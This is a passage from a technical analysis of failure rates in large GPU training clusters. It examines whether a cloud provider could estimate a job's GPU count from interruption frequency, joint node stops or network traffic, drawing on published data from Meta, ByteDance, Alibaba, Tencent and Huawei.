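The mix of failures in a log also depends on the size of the jobs. Hardware faults become more likely with more GPUs and longer runs, but a misspelled file name can stop a job of any size. Thousands of short test jobs therefore add many software failures to a count and hardly any hardware faults. In Shanghai's data, the share of ECC errors in the same set of failures rises from 0.5 to 11 percent when larger and longer jobs get more weight. Minder's records come from distributed jobs, some on more than 1,000 machines, whereas ByteRobust's include every language-model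 training job on the platform.

Minder is also designed to find faulty machines, so an engineer's decision to change the training data doesn't belong in its table. Such decisions are the second-largest category in ByteRobust's table. ByteRobust also recorded far more events, about 600 incidents a day. Minder's rounded percentages are all consistent with a total of 350 faults in seven months, or 1.7 a day, which is close to the average of two a day that Deng and colleagues give for ByteDance's production environment.

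Leaving out software problems and manual restarts closes only part of the gap. GPU memory errors make up 9 percent of ByteRobust's incidents when counted with only InfiniBand errors, operating-system crashes, unavailable GPUs and disk faults. In Minder's table, ECC errors make up 70 percent of the hardware faults inside machines. Better memory in newer GPUs could explain some of the remaining difference, but memory was still a leading cause of interruptions on Meta's H100s. It is more likely that many of the missing memory faults are among the CUDA errors.

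A later paper may also confuse symptoms with causes. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine failures cause over 3,000 interruptions a week in pretraining on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. It gives this figure just after discussing ByteRobust, whose table has 39,687 incidents with explicit errors, or 3,053 a week over 13 weeks. If the figure comes from that table, it includes full disks and bugs in users' programs, and the true rate of machine failures is much lower.

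### Restarts that engineers cause

Restarts often result from decisions or mistakes by the people training the model. Wan and colleagues describe a job on about 1,000 GPUs that needed 28 runs in ten days, or one every 8.6 hours. That is about 8,600 GPU-hours per run, compared with about 46,000 between interruptions in Llama 3's training. Some of the stops came from infrastructure problems and others from changes to the training method. Wan and colleagues don't say how many stops had each cause, but the job got faster over the ten days as engineers introduced improvements at restarts. After some manual restarts, the engineers repeated several training steps to check that the new code gave exactly the same results.

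Two later jobs on the same 9,600-GPU cluster show how much this activity can vary. One trained a conventional model with over 70 billion parameters, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model with over 200 billion. The daily rates below assume 30-day months.

| What resolved the incident | Conventional model, three months | Mixture-of-experts model, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing machines after an explicit failure | 128 | 71 |
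| Replacing suspect machines after a hang or slowdown | 15 | 9 |
| Restoring older code | 12 | 14 |
| Changing code or data as planned | 20 | 31 |
| All incidents | 175 | 125 |
| Incidents per day | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Code changes and rollbacks account for 18 percent of incidents in the first job and 36 percent in the second. Wan and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts training needs more custom optimization, which leads to more manual restarts and more faulty code. The second job also had more machine replacements, 2.7 a day compared with 1.6, so code doesn't explain the whole difference between the jobs. The true totals may be higher, because the table has no row for restarts on the same machines.

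ByteRobust's practice of delaying code changes makes the two kinds of restart harder to separate. If a GPU fails while a change is waiting, ByteRobust can replace the machine and update the code during the same stop, so the job is interrupted once instead of twice. Someone who saw only the failed GPU and the restart would not know about the planned change.

In Shanghai, users' decisions affected even more of the computing. Users cancelled only about 7 percent of jobs, but those jobs had used more than 60 percent of the GPU resources, compared with about 10 percent for failed jobs. Users often cancelled large training jobs to adjust the settings after a sudden rise in the model's error, but they also cancelled jobs that had silently stalled because of infrastructure problems. A hardware fault can therefore appear in the scheduler's log as a cancellation, just as a programming mistake can appear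 as a CUDA error.

The cause of slow training can also be ambiguous. MegaScale's engineers found that about 0.5 percent of machines were substantially slower than the rest, and removing them made the job's speed consistent between runs. But in ByteDance's wider study of slow jobs, Lin and colleagues found that hardware was seldom the cause. Most steps in a slow job lost a similar amount of time, and larger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones.

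Reinforcement learning makes both restarts and idle GPUs harder to interpret, because some GPUs generate practice answers while others update the model. Chen and colleagues restart only the group that has failed, whereas ByteRobust restarts the whole job. In a test on 256 GPUs with frequent, deliberately caused faults, their method raised effective training time from 60 to 80 percent. The GPUs that generate answers can also fall idle while they wait for an outside tool, such as a search engine. A monitor designed for machines that all behave alike would treat these healthy machines as faulty.

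## Can the number of GPUs in a job be estimated from how often it fails?

A job on more GPUs has more parts that can break, so it should stop more often. If the number of GPUs were exactly related to how often a job stopped, someone could calculate one from the other. The records of a single node might be enough, because in ordinary synchronous training every node stops when one fails.

### A constant rate for every GPU

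The simplest model assumes that each GPU causes interruptions at random, independently of the others and at a rate that never changes. If M is the number of GPU-hours between interruptions, a job on N GPUs has an average of

time between interruptions = M / N

hours. With M = 50,000, one GPU would cause an interruption about every 5.7 years, and 10,000 GPUs would cause one every five hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* assumes this value for an H100 and calculates a failure every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs and every 3 minutes on a million.

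Actual intervals vary widely around the average. The probability that a job runs for t hours without an interruption is e^(−Nt/M), so the job on 10,000 GPUs has a 37 percent chance of lasting five hours and a 14 percent chance of lasting ten. The number of interruptions in T hours follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, and its average is NT/M.

A "GPU" in this model includes its share of the server, cables and switches around it, since a fault in any of them can stop the job. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the cables alone. If each link between a network adapter and its switch lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably have a link fail within half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so the arithmetic is right. But Llama 3 had 35 interruptions from switches and cables, or one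 per 607,000 GPU-hours, which is about 14 times rarer than the estimate assumes.

### Do larger jobs fail in proportion to their size?

Meta studied this on two research clusters, one with about 16,000 A100 GPUs and the other with about 8,000, over eleven months and roughly 150 million GPU-hours. Users submitted more than 11,000 jobs a day, most of them small, so Meta could compare jobs of different sizes on the same machines. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. In GPU-hours, that is

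8 × 47.7 × 24 ≈ 9,200

1,024 × 7.9 ≈ 8,100

Under the model, these two numbers should be equal. They differ by about 13 percent, although one kind of job is 128 times as large as the other. No job on these clusters could run for more than seven days, so the 47.7 days must be an average over many shorter runs. The commentary *revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, which takes its title from Meta's study, concludes that a cluster behaves much like a set of independent nodes connected in series, where any single failure stops the job.

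Meta's projections for larger jobs don't match the failure rate measured on 1,024-GPU jobs. Meta expected a job on 16,384 GPUs to fail every 1.8 hours and one on 131,072 GPUs to fail every 0.23 hours. Both figures imply about 30,000 GPU-hours between failures, more than three times the value for the 1,024-GPU jobs. At the measured rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every half hour. The projections probably cover a different set of failures from the measurement.

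The two clusters also differed from each other, despite sharing a design. The larger one had a higher failure rate and needed replacement GPUs about three times as often. Meta suggests that the larger cluster's workloads were harder on the GPUs. The commentary calls this unconvincing and raises the possibility that the cluster was older. Either way, M can differ by a large factor between two clusters with the same design and owner.

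Part of the failure rate came from a few "lemon" nodes, servers that fail repeatedly but appear healthy in between. Meta identified them from each node's history, including how many jobs had excluded it, how many different Xid errors and repair tickets it had, how often it had been out of service, and how many jobs had failed because of it. Removing these nodes cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14 to 4 percent. Meta also says that detecting lemon nodes can improve the completion rate of large jobs by over 30 percent, which the commentary doubts. The drop in failures raises the completion rate from 86 to 96 percent, a relative improvement of only 12 percent.

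The effect on M was much larger. In the model, a job fails with probability 1 − e^(−NT/M). For that probability to fall from 14 to 4 percent, NT/M has to fall from 0.151 to 0.041, so M has to rise by a factor of 3.7. This assumes that the large jobs were all the same size and length and that nothing else changed at the same time. Even so, M seems to have risen severalfold on largely the same hardware because Meta took a few servers out of use.

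### Other fleets on the same scale

Several other operators have published enough data to calculate M. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of effective training on 6,144 GPUs. Lablup had 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs. CoreWeave's *Why Your AI Cloud Training Strategy Is Failing* reports an average of 3.66 days between failures on 1,024 GPUs. The table lists these alongside the figures for Meta's fleets. The Llama 3 figure includes only unexpected interruptions, and the figure for the 32,000-GPU job is calculated with eight GPUs per server.

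| Fleet or job | GPU-hours between interruptions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta research clusters, 1,024-GPU jobs | 8,100 | Measured |
| Beam, 6,144 GPUs | 29,000 | Measured |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | Estimate of a failure every 18 minutes |
| Meta, 72-GPU domains | 38,000 | Assumed in a planning model |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 39,000 | Measured, 17 failures |
| Prometheus | 47,000 to 54,000 | Measured |
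| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 50,700 | Measured |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | Measured |
| CoreWeave, 1,024 GPUs | 90,000 | Measured, in marketing material |

CoreWeave advertises its result as ten times better than an "industry benchmark" of 0.33 days, or 7.9 hours. Meta's figure for 1,024-GPU jobs on its research clusters is the same, so CoreWeave seems to be comparing one benchmark run in 2025 with a mixture of research jobs on A100s. CoreWeave's average is also based on few failures, because the run took place in May and June, and even two full months would have contained only about 17.

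Salpekar and colleagues report two very different interruption rates per GPU in one paper. At the rate they report for 32,000 GPUs, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but they expect an interruption every 18 minutes. They attribute the 18-minute figure to estimates in one place and to production data in another, and do not explain why each GPU would cause almost three times as many failures. Newer hardware or the long network between buildings could be responsible. If the difference is real, someone who used M from the 32,000-GPU job to estimate the size of the larger job would get about 278,000 GPUs instead of 100,000.

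The planning model in the table comes from Quirk and colleagues, who use a more detailed version of the same idea to decide how many spares a cluster needs. They model the cluster as a Markov chain in which the number of broken trays changes at random as trays fail and technicians repair them. They assume that about 1 failure in 19 takes out a whole rack instead of one tray, that detecting a fault takes one minute and restarting the job takes six, and that the job saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds. A job on all 73,728 GPUs in the model would then stop about every 31 minutes and lose about nine minutes each time.

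Quirk and colleagues' formulas agreed with a simulation to within 1 percent on the share of GPU time spent on useful training. Both used the same failure rates, however, so the agreement supports the mathematics but does not show whether real trays fail every 20,000 hours.

### From interruptions back to GPUs

Turning the model around gives an estimate of a job's size from k interruptions in T hours of running:

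N = kM / T

Suppose a provider sees a job stop 20 times in 240 hours and takes M to be 50,000 GPU-hours per stop. The estimate is 20 × 50,000 / 240, or about 4,200 GPUs.

Even if M is exactly right, chance makes the estimate imprecise. At 95 percent confidence, a count of 20 is compatible with a true average of 12.2 to 30.9, so the job could have between 2,500 and 6,400 GPUs. Uncertainty about M matters more. With the count fixed at 20, values of M from 8,000 to 83,000 give between 670 and 6,900 GPUs. Combining both kinds of uncertainty gives a range of about 410 to 10,700 GPUs.

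If the provider watches the job for longer, the counting error shrinks but any error in M stays the same. The counting error falls to about 20 percent in either direction after 100 interruptions, but a job on 4,200 GPUs would take 50 days to have that many.

A job that runs without interruption also gives an upper limit on its number of GPUs. If it runs for 240 hours, the limit at 95 percent confidence is about 620 GPUs if M is 50,000 and about 1,000 if M is 83,000.

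Estimates for jobs of known size can be far off when M comes from a different fleet. With Llama 3's M of 50,700, the formula gives 19,400 GPUs for Meta's 32,000-GPU job and 10,800 for Beam's 6,144-GPU job. For a 1,024-GPU job on Meta's research clusters, it gives 6,400, which is more than Beam used.

For very large jobs, the estimate also depends on whether the hours include recovery time. Salpekar and colleagues subtract 10 minutes of recovery from the 18 minutes between failures, which leaves 8 minutes of training, or 44 percent. *PHOENIX* (2026), which proposes a way to replace failed nodes during training, treats the time between failures as running time and adds the recovery afterwards, so the same numbers would give 18/28, or 64 percent. With these numbers, a provider that measured M in running hours but T in elapsed hours would underestimate the job's size by 36 percent. For a job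 on 4,200 GPUs that stops twice a day, the error would be between 1 and 2 percent.

### Restarts that do not depend on size

Engineers may restart a job once a day to change its code, whether it runs on 500 GPUs or 16,000. Many software bugs are also about as likely to stop a small job as a large one. If such events happen at a rate of a per hour, the job stops a + N/M times an hour, and the formula gives

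estimate = N + aM

With M = 50,000, one restart a day adds about 2,100 GPUs to the estimate. The estimate for a job on 16,384 GPUs would be 13 percent too high, which is tolerable, but the estimate for a job on 500 GPUs would be 2,600. For the ByteDance job on about 1,000 GPUs that needed 28 runs in ten days, the formula gives 5,800.

Meta's comparison of 8-GPU and 1,024-GPU jobs shows almost no sign of stops unrelated to job size. If such stops had been common, the smallest jobs would have had far fewer GPU-hours between failures than the large ones. This is probably because Meta was counting infrastructure failures. Its engineers attributed a failure to a cause if their monitoring had detected that cause between ten minutes before the job ended and five minutes after. The close fit is therefore good evidence about hardware, but a provider that can only see a job stop and start again cannot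 filter failures this way.

On shared clusters, jobs can also interrupt each other. On Meta's research clusters, a large job could push smaller jobs off their GPUs once the smaller jobs had run for two hours. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times. Those interruptions resulted from another job's failures and had little to do with the size of the displaced jobs.

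### Repeated faults and partial restarts

The crash loop also breaks the assumption that interruptions are independent. The 35 restarts may have had a single cause, but the formula counts each of them. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, where seven servers caused 37 interruptions. A job one eighth that size would include about one such server on average, but could easily have none or two, and each would add about five interruptions. That would make little difference to an estimate based on a few months of data, but in a ten-day record with 20 interruptions, one such server could change the estimate by a quarter.

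A provider could reduce this error by merging restarts that occur close together in time or involve the same node. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator for planning AI cluster capacity, also accounts for this problem by modeling both random and systematic failures. *PHOENIX* notes that failures can come in bursts and depend on the system, but its formulas use a single average rate.

Failure rates also change as a fleet ages. The reported early interruption rate on Prometheus implies an M of only about 190 GPU-hours, and M rose about a hundredfold within a year. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's introduction of AMD's MI350X GPUs, reports that the rate of training failures more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed problems that had appeared only at scale, including memory faults and silent data corruption. Over that period, a provider using a constant M would have estimated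 that a job had lost more than half its GPUs, even if the number had not changed.

The estimate can be far too low when only part of a job restarts after a failure. In a large reinforcement-learning run for Beam, the nodes that generated practice answers made up about 80 percent of the job's resources. If one of them failed, the system repaired or replaced the affected group while the training nodes kept running. Only failures among the training nodes, about 16 percent of all failures, restarted the whole job. Failures were spread roughly in proportion to the hardware, as the model predicts, but an estimate based only on whole-job restarts would have been about a sixth of the job's true size.

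In Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs, a fault normally restarts only one replica, which has thousands of GPUs. How often a node restarts would then indicate the size of its replica, but would be little help in estimating how many replicas the job has.

Spares cause a smaller error. A failure among idle GPUs does not stop the job, so the formula should leave out Meta's eight spares in every 72 GPUs, or 11 percent. A provider cannot correct for this with a fixed percentage, because the best number of spares depends on the job and the hardware. When Quirk and colleagues consider only failures, repairs and lost training time, groups of 36 GPUs without their own spares are best under most conditions. When they include the speed gained by keeping more work on NVLink, groups of 72 are always better. The number of spares also differs among cloud customers. According to Prabhudev and Ketkar, in *A developer’s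 guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, companies can end up buying 10 to 20 percent more hardware than they need, as a buffer against failures.

### Could a provider measure M on its own fleet?

A large provider has much better data than the published figures. Prabhudev and Ketkar of Google describe the average time between interruptions as one of Google Cloud's main measures of reliability. The interruptions counted include terminated machines and every interruption of a customer's work that Google's systems can observe, for example through an Xid error. Dividing the GPU-hours of running jobs by the number of interruptions gives M. About 400 interruptions would reduce the counting error to 10 percent. If M is near 50,000, recording that many takes 20 million GPU-hours, or 12 weeks on 10,000 GPUs.

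The provider would have to use the same definition of an interruption for calibration and for the job it wants to measure. Google's measure can miss a restart inside a virtual machine that keeps running, and it may include errors that did not stop a whole training job. Counting broken machines instead of stops would require a different M. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering jobs without replacing hardware, cites a study on 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes alone resolved 73 percent of failures. The figure for ByteDance's 19 large jobs was 23 percent. The number of stops per machine that needs repair can therefore differ severalfold between fleets.

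Even a single provider would need a separate M for each cluster and GPU model. Hoffman and Smith, who manage GPUs that NVIDIA rents from large clouds, say that providers market their capacity as uniform when the underlying hardware is not. The provider would also have to update each M as early failures in new machines taper off and engineers remove bad nodes.

It is less clear whether one cluster's M applies to every job on it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on Reflection's training software. If that holds generally, a provider could calibrate on one customer's jobs and apply the result to another's. But Reflection was comparing its own runs, which presumably used similar software.

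ByteDance's records allow a small test of this. Its conventional and mixture-of-experts jobs on the same 9,600-GPU cluster together had one incident per 92,000 GPU-hours. Using that figure as M, a provider would estimate 7,500 GPUs for the conventional job and 16,000 for the mixture-of-experts job. Counting only the incidents that led to machine replacements would bring the estimates closer to the actual 9,600, at 8,200 and 13,800, but the second would still be 44 percent too high. The test also favors the method, because M comes from the same two jobs whose size it is used to estimate.

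A provider would usually know how many GPUs each customer rents, so it may only need to find out whether a customer with 16,000 GPUs is running one job on all of them or 16 jobs on 1,000 each. With M = 50,000, a node in the large job would stop about every three hours, and a node in a small job about every 50 hours. Across the whole range of M from 8,000 to 83,000, the large job would stop every 0.5 to 5.2 hours and each small job every 8 to 83 hours, so the two ranges do not overlap. Adding one planned restart a day to every small job would lower the bottom of its range to 6 hours, still just above the large job's maximum of 5.2 hours. However, a large job that restarts only one replica at a time could look like several small ones.

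## Do machines that stop together belong to the same job?

Estimating a job's size from how often it stops requires a value for M, which can differ tenfold between fleets. A provider that can see which nodes stop at the same moment could count those nodes instead. If one node fails and all 2,000 nodes of the customer with 16,000 GPUs go idle, they were probably running a single job. If only 125 go idle, the job probably used 1,000 GPUs.

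No published work appears to test whether machines can be grouped into jobs from fault or restart logs alone. The case for this method comes from reasoning about how synchronous training works. The closest methods with published results use network traffic.

### From one fault to a group of nodes

The chain of events starts when one node logs a fault. Some faults are more likely than others to be followed by a job stopping. On Delta, Cui and colleagues found that a communication error with a GPU's power-management unit led to a failed job 97 percent of the time, far more often than an NVLink error did.

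When one node in a job fails, the others stop in one of two ways. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes both from experience at Alibaba Cloud. If the faulty node's network connections break, the processes at the other ends receive an error and exit. This breaks their own connections too, so the crash spreads through the job. If the faulty node simply stops responding, the others wait in a collective operation until it times out. They began waiting in the same step and usually have the same time limit, so they time out at almost the same moment.

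*Astral* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how common each pattern is. Of the problems classified in Tencent's training clusters, 66 percent ended a job abruptly, 17 percent made it hang, 13 percent slowed it down and 4 percent kept it from starting. The slow jobs would not show up as machines stopping together.

The provider may be able to detect a hung job before the timeout. Meng and colleagues found that a GPU's power draw peaks while it computes and drops while it communicates. In a hung job, power should therefore fall on every node, and network traffic should stop. Traffic also pauses between bursts in normal training, but *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical training step on Alibaba's cloud takes about 30 seconds, so a pause of a minute or more would stand out.

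Next, someone replaces the faulty node, and the job restarts on the remaining nodes plus the new one. Most of the group stays the same because operators such as ByteDance keep few spares. If a job on 128 nodes swaps one, the old and new groups share 127 of the 129 nodes that are in either. This ratio, 127/129 or 98 percent, is the Jaccard similarity, a common measure of set overlap.

Jobs do not always restart on the same machines. When the first version of Alibaba's diagnosis software could not find the cause of a crash, it took every node in the job out of service for testing, so the job could not restart on those machines straight away. At Tencent, a job on 8,000 GPUs hung because of a problem with one version of NVIDIA's driver. Engineers did not yet know the cause, and they replaced and rebooted machines in batches for 26 hours.

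Start times are also less exact than stop times. Most tasks on Alibaba's cloud take a couple of minutes to start all their containers (isolated software packages that share a server), and in large tasks the last container can start ten minutes late. Containers disappear just as gradually when a task ends, so a provider would get a more exact stop time from traffic or power than from container records.

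One joint stop is only a clue, but a provider can combine many. For each pair of nodes, it can calculate

similarity = stops that both nodes share / stops of either node

Two nodes in the same job should score close to 1. Suppose one job stops 12 times in a month and another stops 10 times, and three of those stops coincide because of a shared cause such as a power cut. A node from the first job and a node from the second then score 3 / (12 + 10 − 3), or about 0.16. If a node joined a job halfway through the month, the provider should count only the stops after the node joined.

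Multiplying the number of nodes in a group by eight gives the job's size in GPUs. The count may be off by a node or two, for instance if the provider misses the faulty node because it went silent before the others. Liu and colleagues found that customers tend to run jobs in one of a few sizes, such as 128, 512 or 1,024 GPUs, so a group of 127 nodes is probably a job on 128 nodes, or 1,024 GPUs. The error is much larger if only part of a job stops, because the provider then counts only that part.

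### How likely is a coincidence?

Independent hardware faults are a poor explanation for a joint stop. If M is the number of GPU-hours between faults, the probability that an eight-GPU node has a fault within t hours is about

p = 8t / M

For 30 seconds and an M of 50,000, that is

8 × (30 / 3,600) / 50,000 ≈ 0.0000013

or 1.3 in a million. On a cluster of 1,250 nodes (10,000 GPUs), a fault occurs about every five hours. The probability that any of the other 1,249 nodes has a fault of its own within the next 30 seconds is about 1 in 600. A pair like this would turn up about once every four months, and a group of three about once in 400 years. Chance could not plausibly produce a group of 100.

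Dong and colleagues report much less reliable hardware at Alibaba. An H100 there fails after about 200 days on average, so M is only 4,800. Pairs would then occur almost every day and groups of three about every four months, but groups of four only about once in 60 years.

The calculation assumes that one node's fault does not make another's more likely. Research on Titan, a retired American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, suggests that this is not quite true. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, which covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU lifetimes, found that reliability depended on heat removal and closely followed the details of the cooling system and job scheduling. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) treats the lifetimes of Titan's GPUs as related through the distance between their cabinets and the number of network connections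 between them. But these patterns concern how long GPUs last, and a hot corner of the room might double the fault rate there, and therefore p, without making two nodes fail in the same half minute.

New equipment can raise the rate further. In one new Alibaba cluster, network links failed at 10 to 20 times the normal rate because the servers and cables were installed during construction, which contaminated the optical parts. Even so, a twentyfold increase in p would not explain dozens of machines stopping together.

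However, a node can go idle without a fault because jobs end all the time. Liu and colleagues evaluated their system on more than 2 million training tasks over six months, on a cluster with more than 4,000 servers. That works out to about one task ending every eight seconds, or about four in an average 30-second window. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar problem on clusters that run finished models for several customers at once, where closeness in time is not enough to show that one customer's event caused another's. A provider that looks for joint stops should therefore compare only nodes rented by the same customer.

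Checking whether machines stop together repeatedly helps rule out the remaining coincidences. If a customer runs two jobs on 2,000 GPUs each and M is 50,000, each job stops about every 25 hours. The probability that the second job stops by chance within 30 seconds after the first is 1 in 3,000, and the probability of this happening three times in a row is 1 in 27 billion.

### Other causes of joint stops

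A shared cause is a more serious alternative explanation than chance because it can stop hundreds of nodes together on more than one occasion. The table lists the main candidates. The clues in its last column are deduced from how the equipment works, not from tests.

| Cause | Nodes that stop | Clue that it is not one job |
|---|---|---|
| Power failure | A row of racks, and other nodes in the same jobs | Some servers lose power and boot again |
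| Cooling failure | Neighbouring racks, and other nodes in the same jobs | Temperatures rise first |
| Network switch | Nodes connected to the switch, and other nodes in the same jobs | The switch logs a fault; several customers stop |
| Shared storage | Jobs that are reading or writing there | The storage system logs a fault; several jobs stop |
| Maintenance | Nodes on the work schedule, and other nodes in the same jobs | The provider planned it |
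| Customer stops several jobs | All nodes in those jobs | No node has a fault first |

Detailed public accounts of power, cooling or storage failures that stopped several GPU training jobs at once are hard to find, so it is unclear how often these causes would mislead a provider. In Tencent's Astral data centres, each power unit supplies one row of racks and a cooling system, so if a unit failed, the servers in that row would go down and have to reboot. In an ordinary job failure, the healthy servers stay on and their operating systems keep running. The provider can use the management controllers to distinguish the two cases, even on servers where it cannot read anything else.

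A switch failure can make separate jobs look like one. An Astral block has 128 servers, and each of its 16 lowest-level switches connects to all of them. Suppose an older design in which one switch failure cuts off part of every server's network. If four 128-node jobs each have 32 nodes in the block, all four jobs stop, including each job's 96 nodes elsewhere. The provider sees 512 nodes stop together across several parts of the building and could mistake them for one job on 4,096 GPUs. If the four jobs belong to the same customer, only later events would distinguish them, such as a single GPU failure that stops 128 nodes while the other 384 keep running.

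Tencent and Alibaba have made this less likely by connecting the two ports of each network adapter to different switches. When one link fails, the job usually slows down instead of stopping, and technicians can replace the link while training continues. Dong and colleagues say they handle dozens of link repairs a week, most of which do not crash a job. But switches still stop some jobs. Liu and colleagues found cases where a switch crashed or engineers took it offline for an upgrade, and a connection that is down for more than four seconds can end the whole job.

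The provider's network monitoring can miss a faulty switch. In one case at Alibaba, a job on about 1,500 GPUs failed because a switch was dropping packets larger than one kilobyte. The monitoring system tested connections with 64-byte packets, which all got through. Someone relying on the logs would have seen a large group of nodes stop with no fault recorded on the nodes or the switch.

Machines slowing down together is weaker evidence of a shared job than machines stopping together, because a slowdown can spread between jobs through the network. Meng and colleagues describe a machine with a broken PCIe connection that could not take in data fast enough, so the network sent more and more messages telling other machines to pause. Several customers were training models at the time, and some reported that their speed had halved. A GPU fault that crashes one customer's job normally doesn't affect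 other customers' jobs.

Rack layout is of limited help in telling whether machines that stop together belong to the same job, because providers try to place a job's nodes close together. Tencent puts a job within one block or one larger section of the network when it can. A job on 1,024 GPUs could therefore fill one block exactly, and its nodes would also share switches and perhaps a power supply. If the nodes are spread over several sections, a local fault alone cannot explain why they stopped together. Meng and colleagues say such scattered placement is common because customers' demand for GPUs keeps changing.

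Each node replacement gives the provider a better test. Suppose 128 nodes in one block stop together, and the job restarts with one node replaced by a spare in another block. If the remaining 127 nodes and the spare later stop together, a shared job would explain it, but a fault in the first block's switches or power supply would not explain why the spare stopped. If the spare keeps running while the others stop, a local cause becomes more likely.

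Nodes with the same software can log the same error while running different jobs, so identical error messages also don't prove that machines shared a job. The Ohio Supercomputer Center found that PyTorch jobs often ended with timeouts and that all the affected nodes had logged similar messages with Xid 119. It upgraded the driver, which it suspected was the cause, but the timeouts continued. The failed jobs also left processes running, so staff had to reboot the nodes. A provider that waited for every process to exit would not have detected that the jobs had stopped.

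Maintenance should be the easiest cause to exclude, since the provider has its own schedule, but the schedule doesn't show failures that updates cause later. Alibaba releases urgent updates weekly and others monthly. A job can fail when it starts on a machine with a new driver or network setting, and these failures can affect many nodes.

A customer who stops several jobs at once is harder to recognise. The customer may be comparing 16 versions of a small model and cancel them all with one command, or all 16 may depend on a service that has crashed. In both cases the nodes belong to the same customer and there is no equipment fault. Tencent offers cheaper training at night, which can also synchronise jobs. If a customer starts all 16 jobs every evening and stops them every morning, they look more like a single job with each repetition. The provider should therefore give more weight to stops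 that follow a fault on a single node, because a GPU fault in one small job does not normally stop the other 15.

Scheduling can instead make machines from different jobs stop together. On Meta's research clusters, a large job could displace many small ones, whose nodes would stop together and then start together as one job. The joint start would be good evidence that the nodes share the new job, but the joint stop would not show which of them had shared a job before.

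### Grouping machines by network traffic

Huawei Cloud's LLMPrism also has to work out which of a customer's machines form a job, but it uses network traffic records instead of fault logs. Switches copy selected packets to a separate server to record the start time, source, destination, size and duration of each flow of data. LLMPrism does not read the data being sent or install anything in the customer's software.

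The grouping rests on a simple observation. GPUs in one job exchange data with each other, but not with GPUs in other jobs. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Put every GPU in a group of its own.
2. For each flow between two GPUs, merge their groups.
3. Merge any groups that cover exactly the same set of machines.

The last step is necessary because switches do not record traffic inside a machine. In a job on 16 machines with eight GPUs each, tensor parallelism might link the eight GPUs within each machine, while each GPU communicates only with GPUs in the same position on other machines. After the second step, this job looks like eight groups of 16 GPUs. All eight groups cover the same 16 machines, so their Jaccard similarity is 1 and the algorithm merges them into one job on 128 GPUs.

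The rule would merge two jobs that each used four GPUs in exactly the same machines. The algorithm would also miss any job that fits inside a single machine, because such a job sends no training traffic through the switches. Neither problem matters much for identifying very large jobs.

Jiang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a cluster with 2,880 GPUs. It found 19 jobs from one minute of traffic, and the teams running them confirmed the result. With only 19 jobs, the true success rate could still be as low as 85 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The teams were also Huawei's internal customers. Jiang and colleagues say privacy kept them from using outside customers' job settings in larger experiments, although LLMPrism also runs on a platform that partner companies use.

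LLMPrism can also work out how a job divides its model. It first splits the traffic between each pair of GPUs into training steps, since the gaps between flows are much longer from one step to the next than within a step. Pipeline stages exchange messages of one fixed size, while GPUs that combine gradients exchange more data, in flows of several sizes. LLMPrism therefore labels a pair's traffic as pipeline if the flows within a step are usually the same size, and as data-parallel otherwise.

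Packet losses and missing records can cause mistakes in labeling pairs of GPUs. A second pass corrects them based on the rule that if GPU A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then any traffic between A and C must also be data-parallel. In five jobs on 1,024 GPUs each, one minute of traffic was enough to label 96 percent of pairs correctly before this correction and all of them after it.

Finally, Jiang and colleagues compared the reconstructed timing of one 1,024-GPU job with measurements from PyTorch's profiler, which records events inside the training program. The error was within 0.3 percent, or less than a tenth of a second for a 30-second step. Fault logs contain no comparable timing data because they have no entries for normal steps.

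Finding jobs by their traffic is also much faster than finding them by their faults. The 19 jobs averaged at most 152 GPUs. With an M of 50,000, a job of that size would stop about every two weeks, so observing three stops would take about six weeks. Many jobs don't last that long. On Alibaba's cloud, more than half of the containers run for less than an hour. A job on 16,384 GPUs would stop three times in about nine hours, so grouping by faults is much more practical for the largest jobs.

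Failed starts could provide some earlier evidence. Dong and colleagues found that 73 percent of failed tasks failed within the first ten minutes, often before training had begun. A customer who retries several times on the same nodes would produce several joint starts and stops within an hour. But the cloud may assign different nodes on each attempt, and then the group never repeats.

### Systems that already know which machines form a job

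Alibaba's Aegis deals with the reverse problem. It starts with a list of the nodes in a failed job and has to find the faulty one. First it searches the nodes' logs for serious errors, such as a missing GPU or an uncorrectable memory error. If it finds any, it removes those nodes and restarts the job. Otherwise it looks at errors in the connections between nodes. If only one or two nodes report such errors, Aegis removes them, even though one may be healthy.

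If many nodes report connection errors, Aegis checks whether the errors share a source or destination, because connections to and from a failed GPU break first. If they don't, it checks the configuration and the network. As a last resort, it takes all the job's nodes out of service for testing. Dong and colleagues found that 71 percent of failures with errors on several nodes were unrelated to the network.

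A later version of Aegis uses a modified communication library that counts the collective operations each GPU has started. In a hung job, the faulty GPU has started fewer than the others. The library also counts the requests to send data that each GPU has started and completed, which reveals any left unfinished. With these counts, Alibaba could diagnose almost all failures without taking a whole job's nodes offline, up from 77 percent. Alibaba tested this mainly on its own language-model team's jobs, because statistics from outside customers are confidential.

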